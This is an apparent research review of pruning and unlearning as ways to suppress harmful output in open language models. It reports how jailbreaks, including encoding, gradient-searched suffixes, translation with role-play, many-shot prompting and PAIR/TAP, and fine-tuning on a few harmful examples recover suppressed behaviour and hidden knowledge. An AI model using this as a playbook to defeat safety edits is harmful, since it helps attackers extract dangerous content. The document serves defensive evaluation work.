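| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 of 48 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 64 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In Llama, cutting weights in 16 consecutive blocks, mostly in the first half of the model, was enough. Cutting weights only in the second half left the score at 0.67, the same as the intact model's. Cutting weights in the best eight consecutive blocks reduced the score only to 0.61.

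The result for Qwen-14B is more surprising. Cutting the weights in either half alone left the harm score at 0.63 or above, but cutting them in both halves reduced it to 0.13. If harmful answers depended on a single chain of essential steps, breaking the chain in either half should have been enough. The model may have backup routes, so that each half can make up for damage to the other. Alternatively, the damage may build up until the model breaks down, which would fit the repeated letters that the pruned Qwen-14B sometimes produced.

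Orgad and colleagues describe the harmful mechanism as spread across much of the model. Very few weights are critical to it, but those weights are far apart, so it is misleading to picture pruning as cutting one pathway at one point.

But the contrast with refusal may be exaggerated. For the refusal search, the researchers used the earlier method, which cuts about 2,600 times as many weights as the shorter refusal list contains. If those weights are spread evenly, five of Llama's 32 blocks contain about 400 times as many as the list, so even a small stretch received a heavy cut. In the harmful-answer search, narrowing the stretch left fewer weights to cut, and the researchers did not choose others to replace them. Cutting more weights within a few blocks might still work.

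### Evidence against a separate region for safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights and found no part of the weights that was specific to safety. This finding seems to conflict with mechanistic compression.

They looked for patterns of change across many weights, whereas B-TAP looks for individual weights. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version to find what alignment training had changed. They then used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the difference into separate patterns, called directions, and rank them by size. Some proposed defences assume that the largest directions together form a "safety subspace", and that developers could protect a model by controlling how later training changes it along those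 directions.

To test this assumption, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each change to the weights that lay in the supposed safety subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should matter much more for training on harmful answers than for training on maths.

The choice of directions mattered for both maths and harm. In Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30%. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 26%, compared with 25% for a random subspace of the same size. Full fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the model's harm score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the top half gave 2.61, compared with 2.15 for the random subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strongly affect behaviour in general. But in this model they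 made more difference to harm than to maths, so they may still be partly specific to safety.

The researchers also tried the reverse on models fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful answers. Removing the supposed safety directions from the change made by fine-tuning reduced both harm and maths ability. They then compared the main directions of different kinds of training. If harmful fine-tuning and alignment training acted on a common safety mechanism, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with alignment training, but it overlapped most with maths training. The results were similar in one small model that they aligned with preference optimisation. In another, they found no single layer that separated safety from general learning.

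Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose a component has a million weights and training changes all of them by the same amount. If ten are critical for harmful answers, they account for only 0.001% of the total squared change, so a method that ranks directions by size would probably miss them. Conversely, B-TAP would miss a broad pattern in which no individual weight matters much. Ponkshe and colleagues also used small models, and Orgad and colleagues found poor separability in small models too.

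However, Ponkshe and colleagues' results count against a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which alignment training mainly builds a separate safety system inside the model. Most of its changes seem to affect useful and harmful behaviour alike. If alignment training also concentrates harmful ability into a few weights, that is a small part of the total change. Researchers could look for this concentration by checking how much alignment training changed the weights that B-TAP selects in an aligned model, and whether those weights were already critical for harmful answers before alignment training.

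## Is the dangerous knowledge gone, or only blocked?

Most of the dangerous knowledge is probably still in the model. After pruning with B-TAP, a model writes far fewer usable harmful answers, but it can still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger, and a little further training largely restores the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues did not test hazardous facts directly, so the evidence comes partly from research on how models store facts and from studies of other models that had supposedly forgotten something.

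### What a pruned model still understands

Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to target four abilities in turn: writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and judging yes or no whether a request is harmful. They tested all four after each cut. The judge model Command A rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for coverage, accuracy and clarity. The detection score averages the share of harmful requests the model labelled harmful and the share of harmless ones it labelled harmless, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

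| Model | Weights cut for | Harm score (0–1) | Refusal | Explanation (1–5) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 | 98.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 | 84% |
| | Refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 80% |
| | Explanation | 0.03 | 23% | 1.2 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nothing | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 | 99.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 | 89% |
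| | Refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 81.5% |
| | Explanation | 0.51 | 98% | 3.7 | 80.5% |
| | Detection | 0.07 | 81% | 4.5 | 50% |

The refusal rates come from tests without any attack. For the other columns, the researchers supplied an opening to the intact models and to pruned models that would otherwise have refused too often to test.

Cutting the weights for harmful answers reduced Llama's harm score by 93%, while its explanations lost only 0.4 points. Qwen-14B's explanations lost 1.1 points on a scale that spans only 4, which is more damage than Orgad and colleagues' phrase "largely intact" suggests. The explanation scores may also be slightly too high, because each explanation opened with the first ten tokens of an expected answer, which could already hint at what was wrong with the request.

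Orgad and colleagues report that cutting the weights for writing harmful answers left refusal working, and that cutting the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers working. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation and trust it more than a single one. If an injury impairs speech but spares comprehension, speech may simply be more fragile, but fragility can't also explain a different injury that impairs comprehension and spares speech. Writing harmful answers and refusing are close to opposites, however, since a model that refuses less will usually write more harmful answers anyway. A double dissociation between writing harmful answers and understanding harm would be more interesting, but the evidence for that is mixed.

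The best evidence comes from an older, heavier method of disabling refusal. After it was applied, Qwen-14B could still write harmful answers (0.64), but the score for its explanations fell to 2.4 and its detection fell to 53%, close to guessing. The explanations were fluent but wrong. For example, its objection to a request about pirating software was that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and its objection to a cyberattack was the cost.

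Targeting explanation directly was less successful. In Llama, it made the model mostly incoherent on anything related to harm, although its trivia answers stayed coherent. In Qwen-14B, the explanation score fell to 3.7, barely lower than the 3.9 from targeting harmful answers. The cut also raised Qwen-14B's harm score from 0.17 to 0.51 with a forced opening, and Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights had contributed to refusal.

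The researchers could not remove detection from Llama without also damaging its trivia accuracy and coherence. All three declined together as more weights were removed, and eventually collapsed. They regard the cut as successful in Qwen-14B, but the pruned model answered "no" to practically every question, harmful or not, so it may have lost the ability to say "yes". Its average on six language and reasoning benchmarks also fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Two of those benchmarks, BoolQ and RTE, consist of two-way questions, and a model stuck on one answer would do badly on them.

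The lists of weights for the four abilities barely overlap. No pair has a Jaccard index above 0.033, which means that two lists of equal length share at most about 6% of their weights. This doesn't guarantee that the abilities are independent, as the side effects in the table show.

These tests provide little evidence about whether the hazardous facts remain in the model. A model could explain why a nerve agent is dangerous without being able to recall how to make one.

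### How models store facts

In the control experiment described earlier, cutting the weights behind trivia answers reduced harmful output roughly in proportion to the drop in trivia accuracy. Orgad and colleagues suggest that recalling facts depends on low-level language mechanisms that many other tasks also use.

This is discouraging for developers who want to delete hazardous facts by the same method. Most of the chemistry behind a poison is ordinary chemistry, and a model presumably uses the same machinery to recall the hazardous and ordinary parts. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it targeted factual recall in general and compared it only with harmful answers. Deleting hazardous facts requires separating them from other facts. That could be easier, because the general machinery for recall can stay, or harder, because related facts have so much in common.

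In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at individual facts. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, and found that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap also asked what each neuron adds to the running signal. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

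The researchers then switched off neurons to see how many it took to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be traceable.

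An invented example shows why removing a few neurons isn't enough. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the score of the right answer, which leads the next-best answer by 6. Removing ten neurons reduces the lead to 5, and the model still answers correctly. Removing 60 would bring the two answers level.

凤凰网 reports that when Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. A model that has really lost a hazardous fact may therefore give a confident wrong answer rather than no answer, and a judge that rates answers for being specific and convincing could still score it as harmful.

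The "John" neuron also illustrates how pruning can have side effects. Removing it to make a model forget a hacking tool would weaken the model's recall of the Gospel's author. If each neuron contributes only a little, the harmless fact would probably survive the loss of one. But deleting a whole subject could mean removing thousands of neurons, and the small losses would add up.

### Does finding a fact help to remove it?

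*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive idea that the place to change a fact is where the model stores it. The study used causal tracing, in which researchers scramble the model's representation of a question's subject so that it no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original values one layer at a time to see which layers bring the answer back.

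If those layers held the fact, editing them should have worked best. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not help in choosing which feed-forward layer to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, the results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted it far better.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact about a subject from components selected for their effect on the final output. Training only the lookup components made the forgetting hold up better when the question's format changed, and made the facts harder to relearn.

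The two results are compatible because the apparent location of a fact depends on how researchers look for it. Causal tracing shows where restoring information helps a model recall a fact, which need not be where changing a weight helps edit it. B-TAP avoids that mismatch by estimating the effect of deleting each weight and then deleting the weights it selects. However, it selects them by their effect on the output, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such a method may find the components that express knowledge and miss the ones that store it. That would be a serious flaw in a method for deleting facts, but it is close to the intended result for B-TAP, which aims only to stop a model from writing harmful answers.

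A third approach is to identify which representations unlearning should leave alone. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*, argue that unlearning usually fails because it targets representations that are too general. A sentence stating a dangerous fact about a pathogen activates patterns specific to that fact, but also patterns for biology, technical prose and English grammar. An update that disrupts all of them does a lot of damage and may still not remove the fact. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the patterns that many texts share, then exclude those patterns when calculating the weight updates.

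Sondej and Yang tried this on biological and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B. They report that, after an attempt to recover the facts, accuracy was reduced by more than 30 times as much as with earlier methods. B-TAP's protected list follows the same reasoning, but it protects individual weights rather than patterns. If Sondej and Yang are right, the result of the control experiment on trivia may have more to do with the bluntness of targeting all facts at once than with whether facts can ever be separated.

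### Models trained to forget

Developers have published many models trained to forget hazardous material, and researchers can use these to check whether a low test score means the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget the material covered by WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

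Shone and Dunlap checked which letter each model picked, then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. A harmless example is the question of which port secure web traffic normally uses. Suppose training has lowered the probability of the right answer, 443, to 4%, and the three wrong answers each have 1% or less. The model will probably write something else entirely if asked, and may pick the wrong letter, but it still gives 443 a higher probability than the alternatives. There would be no reason to expect that from a model without the knowledge.

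Some of the models picked the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. But 凤凰网 reports that in 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning. Some of the 14 may have been using shortcuts, such as the length of an option, that require no knowledge of hacking.

Shone and Dunlap's work on the neurons themselves is harder to dismiss. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back into first place. If deleting a single fact usually takes 44 to 273 neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to contain the answers to many separate questions. They were more likely interfering with answers stored elsewhere.

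The interference took two main forms. In the first, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal computation, much as a secret phrase triggers misbehavior in a model with a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on multiple-choice questions worked this way. With two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the text shifts the running signal in one consistent direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Since the initial figures are below half, these models were presumably among the nine that had passed the probability test, so passing that test does not prove that the knowledge is gone either.

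The second form blocks the answer near the end of the model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text, worked this way, as did three other methods, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. The right answer seemed to emerge about halfway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. Training had made some neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times more active, or several hundred times with TAR.

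Other researchers have found similar things. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the unlearning method RMU in the same paper as WMDP, and *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* (2024) reports that it works mostly by flooding the running signal with "junk" when the subject is hazardous. Clearing the junk made the model coherent again on those subjects and recovered a large part of the hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. RMU may therefore have erased some facts, or damaged them beyond what this repair could restore. *Erase or Hide?* reports that several widely used methods create neurons that, in effect, suppress the target knowledge, and proposes a training penalty to discourage them.

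Prompts can sometimes recover the facts without any change to the model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten specific information in standard tests, but could still produce it when researchers changed the questions and prompted them strategically. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a best-case recovery rate of 84.3%. Unless a prompt gives away the answer, a model needs something that the unlearning left behind to respond correctly.

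A model can fail a multiple-choice test on knowledge it still has, even if nobody has tried to remove that knowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to attention heads that attended less to the correct option because signals for harm and refusal had combined. Turning down a single feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

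### What this means for pruned models

Nothing indicates that any of the 23 models was made by pruning. Shone and Dunlap describe WMDP-cyber as a setting for methods that train a model to forget a body of text, so their findings don't automatically apply to B-TAP. Training can easily add new interference on top of knowledge that remains because it can change any weight in either direction, whereas pruning can only set weights to zero.

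Pruning could still hide knowledge without removing it. B-TAP makes models refuse more, so a pruned model that has the facts could fail a test of hazardous knowledge because it refuses to answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

B-TAP also probably removes too few weights to delete many facts. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 weights, so the 40,000 to 80,000 that B-TAP removes equal three to seven whole neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to disable dozens or hundreds of neurons to remove one fact. The comparison is rough, because B-TAP scatters its cuts and a single well-chosen weight can matter far more than most. Still, such a small cut could erase thousands of facts about malware, poisons and fraud only if they depended on very few weights, and B-TAP is designed to keep any weight needed for ordinary answers.

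Recovery through fine-tuning also suggests that much of the knowledge survives pruning. Orgad and colleagues found that training a pruned model on a small set of harmful examples largely restores its harmful answers, and so few examples could hardly teach it the facts behind all the other requests. But some answers after fine-tuning have the structure of a harmful response without usable substance, so pruning may have destroyed some of the knowledge, or only some of the model's ability to use it.

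A more direct test would be to disable refusal in a pruned model, give it the WMDP questions before any fine-tuning, and rank the answers by probability. If the right answers ranked first about as often as they do in the intact model, the pruned model would almost certainly still contain the facts. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the K-FADE and CUT models also ranked the right answers low until the researchers removed the interference.

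## Does the suppression survive further prompting?

Pruned models resist most of the prompts that make the original models produce harmful output. The one clear exception is the pruned Llama, where a long series of harmful examples in the prompt brings back much of that output. It is also uncertain how well pruned models would resist prompts that an attacker designed specifically for them.

None of the attacks in this section disables refusal directly, so the pruned models may score low because they refuse more often rather than because they have lost ability.

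### Encoded, translated and optimised requests

Orgad and colleagues tried several attacks that change only the prompt. Encoding rewrites the request in a form such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. An optimised suffix is a string added to the end of the request. A program finds this string by using the model's gradients to search for tokens that make the model comply. Translation puts the request into one of nine other languages, including Chinese and Javanese. A stronger version adds a publicly available English role-play instruction to the translated request. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning.

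| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (Base64) | Not tested | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Translation | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.017 |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |

The gaps in the table are cases where the attack didn't work on the intact model. Llama can't decode Base64, and the suffix search failed on both Qwen models. Base64 encoding was a weak attack even on the Qwen models, where only about a fifth of answers scored above 0.3 before pruning and 2% to 3% scored above it afterward.

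Translation with role-play gives the largest reduction, more than 99% in all three models. But the pruned models scored lower with the role-play instruction than without it. The instruction openly tells the model to ignore its rules, so a model that has become more cautious may recognise it more easily as an attack. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and forced the opening of the response, the pruned Llama and Qwen-32B still scored 0.35 and 0.46, so a score of 0.002 can't mean that the ability has gone.

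The plain translations better show how far the effect spreads. Pruning reduced harm in every language, even though the weights were chosen using English requests. The weakest result was for Swahili in Qwen-32B, where the score fell from 0.131 to 0.049.

### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without a change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that the loss on a harmful answer falls as a power law as the number of examples grows, so each doubling lowers the loss by a similar proportion.

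Orgad and colleagues tested this attack on 400 HarmBench requests that the attack's designers had used to tune it. They ran each request three times and kept the highest StrongREJECT score, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 → 0.001 | 0.078 → 0.006 | 0.103 → 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 → 0.004 | 0.144 → 0.016 | 0.143 → 0.039 |
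| 8 | 0.136 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.015 | 0.150 → 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 → 0.245 | 0.171 → 0.018 | 0.150 → 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 → 0.282 | 0.176 → 0.015 | 0.158 → 0.036 |
| 64 | 0.429 → 0.276 | 0.212 → 0.016 | 0.166 → 0.035 |
| 128 | 0.458 → 0.266 | 0.259 → 0.016 | 0.186 → 0.021 |
| 256 | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The pruned Qwen models stay close to zero throughout. The pruned Llama is almost harmless with four examples, but its score then rises steeply and levels off at 32 examples. It scores slightly higher than the intact model with 16 examples and slightly lower with 32. Both differences could easily be chance (the first is only about 1.3 standard errors), so pruning has no detectable benefit at either point. It helps again with 64 or more examples, but only because the intact model keeps getting worse.

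One possible explanation is that the examples temporarily rebuild the ability that pruning removed. This is an inference, since nobody has examined the internal workings of the pruned Llama while it processes them. It is worth taking seriously because Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that harmful examples in a prompt act like a brief round of fine-tuning on the same examples. They say the examples change the inputs to later components in a way equivalent to changing the weights.

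An invented example shows how earlier text in a prompt could undo the effect of pruning. Suppose a neuron has two weights of 2 and receives inputs of 3 and 1, which gives (2 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 8. Pruning the second weight sets it to zero and lowers the result to 6. If earlier text in the prompt raises the first input from 3 to 4, the result is 8 again. The text has the same effect as restoring the pruned weight, at least for this request.

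Chen and colleagues also tracked how the intact Llama-3.1-8B represents a harmful request as the number of examples increases. With one example, the representation lies among those of other harmful requests. It moves steadily away as they add more examples, and with 16 it lies among those of harmless requests. The pruned Llama's score rises over much the same range. However, the same drift occurs in Qwen2.5-7B, so drift alone can't explain why the suppression fails only in the pruned Llama. The mathematical argument also assumes the examples' combined effect is small, which is harder to justify with dozens of them.

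The drift might also have more to do with refusal than with ability. If a request no longer registers as harmful, the model has less reason to refuse it, and any ability that survived pruning will show in its answer. The scores for long prompts fit this explanation fairly well. With 256 examples, the pruned Llama scores a little over half as much as the intact one. The ratio was similar when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and forced the opening of the response (0.35 against 0.67). The pruned Qwen-14B had little ability left to expose. The pruned Qwen-32B had more, but many-shot prompting doesn't overcome that model's refusal very well even before pruning.

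But if the examples only overcame refusal, the pruned Llama should also have scored about half as much as the intact one with 16 examples. Instead, it scored at least as much. Either pruning made its refusal easier to overcome with examples, or the examples also restored some ability. The model may also have copied useful passages from them. Researchers could learn more by disabling refusal in the pruned Llama before adding examples. If its score still rose, the examples must do more than overcome refusal.

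Models also differ in what they learn from examples. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful exchanges with harmless ones in which the assistant was helpful. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful requests as the harmful share rose, and with fewer when they added harmless exchanges. It therefore seems to learn something specific to harmful requests, not just that the assistant always complies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied whatever the mixture. The pruned Llama's weakness may therefore come partly from the original model, which was also the most vulnerable of the three in Orgad and colleagues' study.

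Dai and Patel found that harmless examples made OLMo-3.1-32B more likely to comply with harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but not after preference optimisation. Harmful answers in the smaller OLMo-3-7B also became much easier to separate by pruning after preference optimisation. Together, these results fit the idea that preference training separates harmful compliance from general helpfulness.

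A company that hosts a model can defend against many-shot prompts without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues add one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, and report that this makes the attack much less successful. Like a safety prompt, this defence offers little protection for an open-weight model.

### Attacks designed for the pruned model

Si and colleagues tested their pruned Mistral-7B against four automated attacks. GCG is the suffix search described above. AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutating and recombining them. In PAIR, a language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. TAP explores several branches of such revisions. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

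| Attack | Intact | Pruned (beam search) | Circuit breaking | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0.67% | 0% | 2.00% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 21.8% | 55.7% | 8.33% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 13.5% | 6.70% | 4.33% |

Pruning helped against all four attacks, whereas circuit breaking did nothing against PAIR. Goal prioritisation did best overall, but it depends on a safety prompt that can be removed. The pruned model is still far from safe under attack, since PAIR raised its rate of unsafe answers from about 1% on plain requests to 22%.

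Pruning also made every attack less successful against the three other language models that Si and colleagues tested this way, though by varying amounts. The Llama-3 variant whose safety training had broken down remained the most vulnerable. PAIR succeeded against it 68.2% of the time before pruning and 43.0% afterwards.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacks were designed for. In a transferred attack, the attacker writes prompts that work on the original model and tries them on the pruned one. An adaptive attacker studies the pruned model and revises the prompts until one works. A suffix found using the original model's gradients may depend on small details of its weights, so almost any change to them could stop the suffix from working. A defence that blocks transferred prompts may therefore do little more than make the attacker repeat the search on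 the pruned model.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, measured the difference for another kind of weight edit, which amplifies the attention heads and neurons that help a model detect harm and refuse. The edited Mistral-7B gave safe answers 87% of the time against suffixes designed for the original model, but only 62% of the time against suffixes found by searching again with the edited model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 89% to 70%, while for Llama-3-8B it barely changed (99% and 98%). The first test therefore considerably overstated the edit's protection for Mistral and Qwen, though the edit still helped, since the unedited versions were safe only 36% and 30% of the time in the second test.

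Neither pruning experiment clearly includes the harder test of searching for new attacks on the pruned model. Si and colleagues name the original Mistral-7B as the target of their attacks and don't say whether they repeated the searches on the pruned model. They also used Mistral-7B to write the prompts for PAIR and TAP, and a more capable model might have written better ones. Orgad and colleagues write that they ran the suffix attack "against the pruned model", which could mean that they searched for a new suffix or reused the old one. If they searched again, the pruned Llama's score of 0.002, even on the 25 requests used in the search, is strong evidence that this kind of attack fails. If they reused the old suffix, the score shows only that one string stopped working.

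Other defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. With tailored attacks and much more computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They succeeded every time against circuit breaking, which did well in three of Si and colleagues' four tests. They also held a competition in which over 500 human attackers broke every defence they were given.

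None of the 12 defences used pruning, which might resist attacks better than they did where it has removed the model's ability to produce harmful content and not just strengthened refusal. The earlier scores with refusal disabled are therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve than any of the scores in this section. With refusal disabled, Qwen-14B is much better protected than Qwen-32B, although they look almost equally safe against the prompts tested here.

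### Information that the user supplies

Even if a model lost all its hazardous knowledge, a user could put it back in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a model that has to forget tigers. The model still needs to know about cats, size and stripes to understand other animals, such as zebras. A user can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same would be true of a model that had never encountered tigers in training, so a better unlearning method can't solve the problem.

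This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the model can still use what the user supplies, which isn't always true. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested Gemma-2B-IT after several kinds of unlearning by putting the forgotten facts in the prompt. The model's ability to answer questions about them was 15.5% to 100% lower than before unlearning. The paper treats this as unwanted damage, since a model should be able to use a document in its prompt. A developer worried about weapons might welcome the loss, but the same model would be poor at moderating text about weapons.

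Users may not need to supply the facts. Like the Microsoft study, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt.

B-TAP may also be exposed to this problem. It targets the writing of harmful answers, and although a user can't simply type in a missing skill, many-shot prompting comes close because each example demonstrates the skill. B-TAP also protects the weights needed for ordinary reasoning, so if a user described a dangerous task in neutral terms, the pruned model might treat it as an ordinary problem and solve it with those weights. Encoding and translation don't test this, because they disguise the wording of a request without changing its meaning.

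Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Users can also easily disable filters on open-weight models.

The problem is likely to be worse for agents, models that can use tools such as web search. An agent can look up missing information itself, so the user doesn't have to know it. Orgad et al. and Si et al. tested their pruned models on single requests without such tools. A low harm score in these tests is weak evidence about what an agent built on the same model could do.

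## Does the suppression survive fine-tuning?

The suppression does not survive well when someone trains the pruned model on harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful output, although the recovered answers tended to be less useful. Training on harmless data weakened the suppression less, but the difference varied widely between models.

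Relearning is the recovery of a suppressed ability through further training. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, it changes the model's weights, so the attacker needs either a copy of the model or a service that will fine-tune it.

### How training undoes a cut

Fine-tuning can move a pruned weight away from zero. It adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the weight's input multiplied by an error signal that reflects how a change in the weight's output would affect the loss. The weight's own value isn't part of this product, so training can update a weight that pruning set to zero like any other.

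B-TAP cuts weights that support harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers is especially likely to move many of these weights back toward their old values, because restoring them reduces the training loss.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, can't revive a whole neuron if all its incoming and outgoing weights have been set to zero and it has no other inputs. Its output is zero and no error signal reaches it, so the gradients for those weights are zero too. But the rest of the network can still learn to do what the neuron did.

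A toy network with two routes shows both kinds of recovery. Each route multiplies an input of 1 by a weight, and the output is the sum of the two results. The weights start at 3 and 1, so the output is 4. Pruning sets the first weight to zero, which reduces the output to 1. An attacker then trains the network to produce 4 again, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each trainable weight is the output minus 4, and each training step subtracts a quarter of the gradient from the weight.

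| Training steps | Output if the cut weight stays at zero | Output if it can grow back | Value of the cut weight as it grows back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 3.63 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 3.81 | 1.41 |

Holding the cut weight at zero slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it, because the second weight compensates for the cut one by growing from 1 toward 4. When both weights can change, the output recovers faster, but the weights settle at 1.5 and 2.5 instead of their original 3 and 1. A researcher who checked only whether the cut weight had regained its old value would therefore underestimate the recovery.

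A real model has far more routes than this, since B-TAP leaves nearly all of its weights in place and fine-tuning can adjust all of them. An attacker also has no reason to hold the cut weights at zero.

The toy network recovers only because its second route carries a usable signal. If that route's input were zero, its gradient would also be zero, and training would not help while the first route stayed cut. Quick recovery in a real model therefore suggests that most of what it needs for harmful answers, including the relevant knowledge, remains after pruning.

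### Training on harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues took 30 harmful requests and answers from a public collection, checked by hand that the answers were harmful, and fine-tuned intact and pruned models on them. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, with and without a forced opening. The pruned models' StrongREJECT scores largely recovered.

The pruned models looked somewhat better in the usefulness ratings given by the judge model, Command A. In the tests with a forced opening, the intact models had a median rating of 9 out of 10 in all three cases. The pruned models were rated lower, with more answers scoring between 1 and 4.

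Some of the weaker answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable detail. Others stopped before the important part, changed the subject, or argued against the request. Fine-tuning on thirty examples may be enough to teach a pruned model what a compliant answer looks like without fully restoring its ability to write one.

This experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could recover. Orgad and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, even though they found that this score overrates empty answers. An attacker would instead choose the settings that gave the most useful answers, and could collect more than 30 examples. Repeating the experiment with 100 or 1,000 examples would show whether the gap in usefulness closes. If it did, pruning would only slightly increase the work needed for an attack.

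### Training on harmless data

People often fine-tune a model for harmless reasons, such as improving it at customer service, but this can accidentally weaken its refusal. To test whether pruning helps, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests without any other attack. The table gives the StrongREJECT scores before and after fine-tuning.

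| Model | Intact, before → after | Pruned, before → after | Rise when intact | Rise when pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 | 0.274 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
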